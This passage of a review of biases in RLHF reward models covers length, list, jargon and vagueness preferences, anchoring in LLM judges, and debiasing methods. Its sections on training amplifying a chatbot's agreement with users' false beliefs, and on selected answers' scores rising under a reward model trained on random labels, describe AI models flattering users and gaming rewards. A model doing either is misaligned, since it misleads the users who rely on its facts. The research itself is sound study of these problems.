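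The audit also found a preference for the writing styles of particular language models. The researchers took 4,800 answers that 24 language models had written to real users' prompts, and calculated how probable each answer was according to ten models, which could overlap with the 24. To measure how much an answer resembled one model's writing in particular, they subtracted the median figure for the other nine models from that model's figure. The absolute correlation between this measure and the reward scores averaged only about 0.1, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some language models. Squared, these larger correlations correspond to 4 to 16% of the variation in the ranking of answers.

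This doesn't prove a bias, because a capable model's typical writing may be better than a weak model's. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models may have learned to recognise the language models that wrote much of their training data. If raters often preferred one model's answers for their accuracy, its phrasing would appear mainly in winning answers, and a reward model could learn to prefer that phrasing even if no rater did.

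### Reference points in the prompt

Two of the audit's tests come close to testing a reference point. In one, the researchers moved the correct answer around a list of options and found that every reward model favoured some positions, by 2 to 28%. The order of this list was part of the text the reward model received, unlike the order in which a rater reads two answers.

In the other test, the user suggested an answer to a factual question. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the best model scored the wrong answer highest 24% of the time, and the other newer models did so 31, 43 and 58% of the time. The older model had the highest rate, 63%, but that can't all be agreement with the user. When the user suggested the correct answer, it scored that answer highest only 60% of the time, down from 100% without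 a suggestion, so almost any change to the prompt seems to have disturbed its scores.

A wrong answer suggested by the user could shift a reward model's scores because it acts as an anchor or because the model rewards agreement with the user. To tell these apart, an experimenter could put the same answer in the prompt without endorsing it, for instance as something the user has already ruled out. If scores still moved towards it, agreement with the user could not be the reason.

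The clearest evidence on anchoring concerns LLM judges, which write out a verdict and can read other information in their instructions. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight language models mark 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, many times each. Some instructions contained only the task, the text and the marking criteria. Others also said that the text was a revision, and gave the attempt number and a random previous score below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower marks with the added information. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, while Llama 3.1 8B's marks hardly changed.

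In human anchoring, the size of the number matters. According to Kapetanovic and colleagues, people in Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment guessed that 25% of African countries were in the United Nations after a wheel stopped at 10, and 45% after it stopped at 65. For one creative-writing text, however, the size of the previous score made little difference to GPT-4.1's marks. The model gave the text an average of 5.00 with no added information, 4.80 when told only that it was a revision, and 4.36 when given a previous score, with little difference between scores of 1.0 and 3.9. The model may have treated the text as one that someone had already rejected. On a summary, its marks rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the previous score, which looks more like ordinary anchoring.

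The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because it never included a high previous score and the instructions with a score also contained the attempt number. In a second experiment, GPT-4.1 classified messages that people had already classified, but it was shown a wrong earlier label. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 68%, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of the 167 messages that it had classified correctly without that label.

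No published experiment appears to have tested whether an earlier score shifts the output of a scalar reward model, which returns only a number. An earlier score could affect such a model directly only if someone had written it into the conversation. An indirect effect is more likely, since LLM judges label training data. If earlier scores in a judge's instructions shift its verdicts, a reward model trained on those verdicts learns from the shifted labels.

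Even if a reward model anchored like a person, the bias might not come from the raters. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) repeated the United Nations question and several variations with six small language models, including GPT-2, which OpenAI released before RLHF became a standard part of building chatbots. The higher number usually raised the model's expected answer, but the size of the increase varied widely between models.

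### What happens when a chatbot trains against the scores?

Shapira and colleagues derive how far the idealised last step of RLHF enlarges a reward model's bias towards agreement. Let p be the share of a chatbot's answers that agree with a user's false belief before training. Then

share after training = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

where m₁ is the average of exp(score/λ) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the others, and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If m₁ is three times m₀, a chatbot that agreed half the time will agree 75% of the time. One that agreed 1% of the time will reach only about 3%. The same reward model can therefore do a lot of damage to a chatbot that is unsure of its facts and very little to one that rarely gives in.

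The exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores, so an audit that compares only average scores can miss a shift toward agreement. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 4. Agreeing answers have the lower average, 0.4. With a strong penalty (λ = 10), a chatbot that agreed 50% of the time before training agrees 49% of the time afterward. With a weak one (λ = 1), it agrees 70% of the time, because training makes the agreeing answers that score 4 much more common.

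In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that gaps in reward changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also cite public accounts in which OpenAI attributed unwanted changes in a deployed chatbot to giving too much weight to short-term user feedback. Those accounts are consistent with the theory, but they can't be used to separate the effect of the reward from that of the training method.

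Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Singhal, Park and others in which longer answers got higher rewards and the resulting chatbots became wordier. A developer who generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one gets the same effect without retraining. In Fein and colleagues' audit, the correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt averaged 0.10 in absolute value. If length and score both followed a bell curve, keeping the higher-scoring of two answers would shift the average length by about 0.06 standard deviations, and keeping the highest-scoring of 64 by about 0.23. For models that penalise length, the shift would be towards shorter answers.

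Wu's damaged reward models show how selecting answers by reward score can go wrong unnoticed. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger subsets. The selected answers' scores kept rising, even when the model selecting them had been trained on random labels. In that case, scores from a reward model trained on the original labels did not rise. This second model is an imperfect check because its scores also correlate with length.

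A reward model's biases do not always reach the chatbot trained with it. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama chatbot using one of the Skywork reward models from the audit, which penalises expressions of doubt. The chatbot's confidence and factual accuracy did not change, though both worsened when a penalty for length was added. Perhaps the chatbot rarely expressed doubt to begin with, which would leave little for training to amplify under Shapira and colleagues' formula.

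### Inherited, weakened, amplified or independent?

Nobody has measured the biases of one group of raters on isolated features, trained a reward model on that group's choices, and then retrained it on choices without those biases. The table therefore gives the category that best fits the evidence for each bias, though in several cases the evidence doesn't favour any category.

| Bias | Category | Reason |
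|---|---|---|
| List formatting | Probably inherited | People and reward models prefer lists about equally often |
| Technical wording | Weakened | People's dislike of it almost disappears in reward models |
| Length | Largely independent | People preferred shorter versions, and a lean appears even with random labels |
| Vagueness | Probably independent | Reward models favoured it much more often than the human judges did |
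| Values and writing styles of particular language models | Independent | Differences persist after identical training on the same ratings (values); style may come from the training data |
| Agreement with the user | Undecided | Reward models and people have similar skews but disagree about individual pairs |
| Confident tone | Undecided | No human judgements of the same answers |
| Anchoring on an earlier score | Untested | Evidence covers LLM judges only |

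"Probably inherited" somewhat overstates the evidence on lists, because another reward model supplied most of the labels. The models probably didn't amplify the preference for lists, even though lists won 65.5% of the training comparisons and 89.5% of the isolated pairs. People chose lists about as often as the models did when the content was the same, so the increase probably comes from removing other differences between the answers. No bias is clearly amplified at the reward-model stage. The best evidence of amplification is for agreement with the user, where it happens later, when the chatbot is trained to maximize the reward model's scores.

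## Can the distortions be removed in rating or in training?

Changing how ratings are collected can only fix biases that come from raters. Wu's reward models, for example, developed a length bias from random labels, which no change to the rating screen would have prevented. To fix biases that don't come from raters, developers have to change the reward model or its training data.

### Changing how people rate

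Randomising which answer comes first stops an order effect from consistently favouring one kind of answer, such as answers from a company's newest model. The effect remains in each rating, however, and still shrinks the differences between scores. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of how people judge adverts in chatbot answers, showed 12 students and researchers each pair in a random left-right order. It also kept the same advertised product or company from appearing in consecutive questions, which may have limited the influence of the item rated just before. These precautions are good practice, but the study didn't test them, because nobody rated the pairs without them.

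The clearest measurement of the order bias that remains after randomising comes from *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, which describes an automated evaluator that compares two replies and learned to favour the one it received first. As with human ratings, comparing the results from both orders separates the effect of order from that of content. The effect of order on the scores was on average 1.5 times as large as that of content. Randomising the order balanced this effect across examples but left it in every score. Combining the scores from both orders removed it, and the evaluator's choice then matched the human preference 64.7% of the time.

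Asking people to judge the same pair twice can reveal choices with no stable preference behind them, but it doesn't remove the distortions by itself. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied how chatbots should use what they remember about a user. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. If all the pairs were equally difficult and nobody declared a tie, each person would have picked their usual favourite about 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Choices marked "much better" were more consistent than those marked "slightly better", so the researchers tested models only on the former. This reduces noise, but it discards the close comparisons, where reference points probably matter most, instead of correcting them.

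A rater who always picks the longer answer would pass this check perfectly. Ghafouri and colleagues give a subtler example, in which one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent for months while judging different things. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) asked people to choose suitable actions for a robot, had everyone repeat the same 20 of 1,800 scenarios, and gave more weight to people whose answers matched. Such weighting reduces the influence of careless raters but increases that of anyone with a consistent bias.

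Asking for both scores and comparisons can also reveal when a rater's answers depend on the form of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1971 paper by Lichtenstein and Slovic on people who choose A over B but rate B higher on a numerical scale. Each format should also remove a distortion that the other allows. Comparisons cancel a change in the rater's overall standard. Scoring answers separately makes them harder to contrast, and that contrast may be what makes extra steps noticeable. No trial with AI outputs seems to have tested either prediction.

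People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, so response times indicate how strongly they prefer what they choose. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reports that the times add information about strong preferences but little about weak ones. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that recording them takes almost no extra effort.

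Pooling choices from people who want different things hides how strong their preferences are, and response times could remove this distortion. In the Pell Grant example, if the students who benefited chose much faster than the rest, a developer could infer that the information was worth including on average. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives a method for doing this even when the raters are anonymous. The method assumes that people gather evidence until it reaches a common threshold, and the standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times. A rater may also choose quickly because bold text drew their attention, which could make a biased choice look like a strong preference.

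### Adding counterfactual pairs to the training data

Counterfactual data augmentation adds training examples in which a suspect feature appears only in the losing answer. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who had found that reward models favour several features more than people do, took comparisons from the Skywork collection in which neither answer had the feature. They used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer and kept the other answer as the winner. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena so that the new data would not differ too much from the old.

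Suppose a reward model scores the winning answer 1 point above the original losing answer but gives a bonus of 1.5 points for jargon. If the losing answer is rewritten with jargon, the model will score it 0.5 points above the winner, and training on the added pairs will correct this by lowering the bonus. But jargon never appears in the winning answer in those pairs, so nothing in them stops the bonus from falling below the value that readers place on technical wording.

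After the extra training, the models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of isolated pairs on average, down from 39.4%. The average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
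| Technical wording | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and technical wording. The models had already favoured lists about as often as people did, so training them against lists made them less like people. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases for lists and agreement to overcorrection. Three of the paper's authors supplied the human judgements for vagueness, so the largest improvement is also the least independent. Both the added training pairs and the test pairs came from rewriting by a language model, so the reward models may have learned partly to recognise that kind of rewriting.

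### Giving suspect choices less weight

Horter and colleagues leave the recorded choices alone and change how much each one counts. They multiply the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number β, which standard training sets to 1 for every choice. An LLM judge estimates D, the probability that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and then

β = logistic(k(θ − D)), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

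The threshold θ is the estimate at which a choice loses half its weight, and k sets how abruptly the weight falls. The larger of the two experiments used θ = 0.4 and k = 30.

One example is the Linda problem. People read that Linda studied philosophy and cared about discrimination, and then say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

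Suppose the LLM judge gives this mistaken choice a D of 0.5 and the correct choice a D of 0.3. The mistaken choice then gets a β of logistic(−3), or about 0.05, and the correct one gets logistic(3), or about 0.95. If three raters make the mistake and one does not, ordinary training scores the wrong answer 1.1 higher. With the weights, the right answer scores about 2.6 higher, so a difference of 0.2 between the judge's two estimates is enough to overturn a three-to-one majority.

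The judge assesses the choice a person made as well as the situation. A rater with statistical training who gets the Linda problem right therefore keeps almost full weight, even though the problem makes a mistake likely. In a test on the smaller dataset, the trained language model answered correctly 54.6% of the time when the weights depended on both the choice and the situation, but only 9.4% of the time when they depended on the situation alone.

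The larger dataset had about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases. The researchers turned each question into a choice between the correct answer and a biased one. By default, they labelled the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train a language model.

| Labels favouring the biased answer, for each one favouring the correct answer | Correct answers with β = 1 | Correct answers with varying β |
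|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, the language model answered 42.4% correctly. The method therefore did more than limit the damage from the biased labels.

However, none of these labels came from raters of ordinary AI outputs. The researchers simulated them from test questions with known answers and known traps. The results also depended heavily on how well an LLM judge could identify each bias. For the 21 biases it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with standard training. For the four it identified with less than 55% accuracy, the share rose by at most 1 point. An LLM judge may recognise a textbook fallacy far more easily than a rater's excessive liking for bold text.

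The method also needed some correct answers in advance. Horter and colleagues used them to choose k and θ. They also checked the judge on 20 labelled examples of each bias and reversed its estimates where it was systematically wrong. Without such a check, the judge's own biases could determine which ratings count. For instance, the LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose agreeable answers much more often than people did.

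### Correcting the scores of a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model takes a lot of computing, so some researchers adjust the model while it is scoring answers. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) targeted five features in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*: length, number of paragraphs, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They looked for neurons, the network's computing units, whose activity rose or fell with each feature across 500 examples. They then fixed those neurons at their median activity. The aim is for the model to score every answer as if it had a typical length and amount of formatting.

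They tested two reward models, GRM (2 billion parameters) and FsfairX (7 billion). The table compares their method with a simple penalty that subtracts 0.001 points per character. It gives each model's accuracy on RewardBench, separately for pairs in which the better answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter.

| Reward model and correction | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter |
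|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 89.9% | 89.3% |
| GRM, neurons fixed | 90.2% | 89.4% |
| GRM, length penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| FsfairX, none | 95.1% | 77.9% |
| FsfairX, neurons fixed | 95.3% | 78.0% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% |

Fixing the neurons avoided the penalty's trade-off mainly because it changed so little. FsfairX was much worse at recognising a better answer when that answer was shorter, and the correction barely changed this gap. The researchers suggest this is because they fixed less than 0.1% of FsfairX's neurons, compared with 1.7% of GRM's.

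Shinoda and colleagues also used the reward models to label new comparisons for training chatbots. After the correction, GRM preferred the longer answer in 51.7% of these comparisons, down from 54.9%, while FsfairX's rate stayed at about 63%. Chatbots trained on corrected labels from either model usually did slightly better on benchmarks. For example, Llama 3 8B's win rate on a length-adjusted benchmark was 39.5% when trained on FsfairX's corrected labels, compared with 37.8% on its uncorrected ones. The correction hardly changed how often FsfairX favoured any of the five features, so this improvement may have another cause, such as chance variation between training runs. LLM judges scored the benchmarks, so the results don't show whether people would notice a difference.

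Fein and colleagues remove a direction from the reward model's internal state, the list of numbers from which it computes the score. To find the direction for length, they subtract the average state for concise answers from the average state for padded versions of the same answers. If the state were (3, 4) and the length direction were (1, 0), removing it would leave (0, 4). In the older of their reward models, which favoured long answers, removing the length direction lowered the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. In all five models, the method also reduced the penalty for expressing doubt, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to no lower than 69.3%.

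Fein and colleagues could not use the method to make the reward models resist a user's wrong suggestion without also making them less likely to accept a right one or causing some other harm. If a reward model represents agreement with right and wrong suggestions in the same way, removing that representation affects both.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another, which they call reward bias substitution. In one experiment, training a small Llama chatbot against a Skywork reward model left its confidence and accuracy unchanged. They also tried adding length penalties of 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens of answer. They ran each version four times, for 600 training steps, then tested the chatbots on general multiple-choice questions and on trivia questions without answer options.

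| Measure | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence in trivia answers | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but it also made the chatbot less accurate on trivia and more confident. Its confidence became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. The size of the accuracy drop is uncertain because the confidence interval with the strongest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

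It is less clear that the pressure moved from length to confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy, which can happen without any reward for confidence. Lamparth and colleagues reason that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models already give hedged answers lower scores. They acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the scores came to depend more on stated confidence, and that they used only one reward model, one chatbot and one set of training prompts.

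A simplified model in the paper shows how substitution can occur. Suppose a score is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations and following a bell curve in the starting chatbot's answers. If the developer removes length from the score, then

change in the trained chatbot's average confidence = −ρ/λ

where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting chatbot's answers, and λ is the penalty strength, as before. If that chatbot's confident answers tend to be short, so that ρ is −0.5, and λ is 1, removing length raises confidence by half a standard deviation. The change in accuracy follows the same formula, using the correlation between length and accuracy. It falls if the chatbot's longer answers tend to be more accurate.

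Because these correlations belong to the starting chatbot, the same corrected reward model can improve one chatbot and harm another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish these cases in general, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected scores to train at least two starting chatbots, or to select their answers, and then measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user as well as correctness.

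Even a test for the bias that a correction targets can mislead if it pools answers to different prompts. Lamparth and colleagues examined a published correction that estimates how much of each score can be predicted from the answer's length alone, then subtracts that amount. When answers to all prompts were pooled, the correction cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and in one model the correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23. RLHF compares answers to the same prompt, so the reduction seen in the pooled data would not have carried over to training.

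Shinoda and colleagues came closer to the recommended test, because they measured all five features in the answers of chatbots trained on their labels. When GRM supplied the labels for a Gemma chatbot, the length penalty made answers 22% shorter but raised the average number of exclamation marks per answer from 0.50 to 0.66. Fixing the neurons left that average at 0.49 and shortened answers by only 2%. The increase is small and may be due to chance, but a developer who measured only length would have missed it.

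### Which preferences should a developer remove?

Every correction in training needs a standard for what raters should prefer. Few people would defend a preference for whichever answer appears first, but raters may prefer headings because they make an answer easier to use. Shinoda and colleagues treat bold text and paragraph breaks as spurious without testing whether they help readers. Their motivating example is more persuasive than this general rule. In it, a reward model scores a well-formatted but false explanation of autumn leaves above a plain, correct one.

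The example suggests a narrower aim of keeping formatting from outweighing accuracy. If a correct answer scores 2 points higher than a false one and formatting adds 0.3, the correct answer ranks higher with or without formatting, and formatting changes the ranking only when scores are otherwise close. But RLHF with even a small formatting bonus can still produce a chatbot that puts everything in bullet points, so a developer also has to decide how much formatting is too much.

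Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They reply that their method intervenes only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the Linda problem, where logic determines the answer, but it doesn't help with lists or a friendly tone, because logic doesn't determine how much readers should like them.

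For those features, raters can supply part of the standard if they judge the feature in isolation. Bharadwaj and colleagues take people's skew on counterfactual pairs as the target, so an ideal reward model would favour lists as often as people do, not half the time. Comparison with the human judgements showed that, by this standard, their own correction for lists was a mistake. These judgements were also more considered than a quick vote, since each participant judged at most three pairs per study and had to justify every choice in writing. But written reasons don't guarantee reflection, as people in Wu's choice-blindness experiment readily justified answers they had rejected.

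Isolating a feature can itself distort raters' judgement. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that their pairs made the features more salient than they are in ordinary answers. Their jargon example turns a plain remark about healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Readers who reject that sentence may still welcome technical terms in an answer to a technical question. The list pairs came from short, single-sentence questions, so they don't test whether people want bullet points in other kinds of writing, such as a letter of condolence. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest further checks that a preference is genuine, such as whether it lasts over time and stays the same when the wording changes. Applying these checks to isolated features would give a firmer standard than a single majority vote.

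With such a standard, a developer could match the reward model's preference for a feature to readers' own preference instead of removing it. People would judge the added counterfactual pairs, and the developer would use their choices as training labels instead of making the version with the feature lose every time. The reward model could then learn to favour lists about as much as readers do and to mark down jargon they dislike. This approach suits features that people can evaluate by reading. It works less well for a confident tone, which deserves credit only when the answer is right, because raters may not know whether it is.
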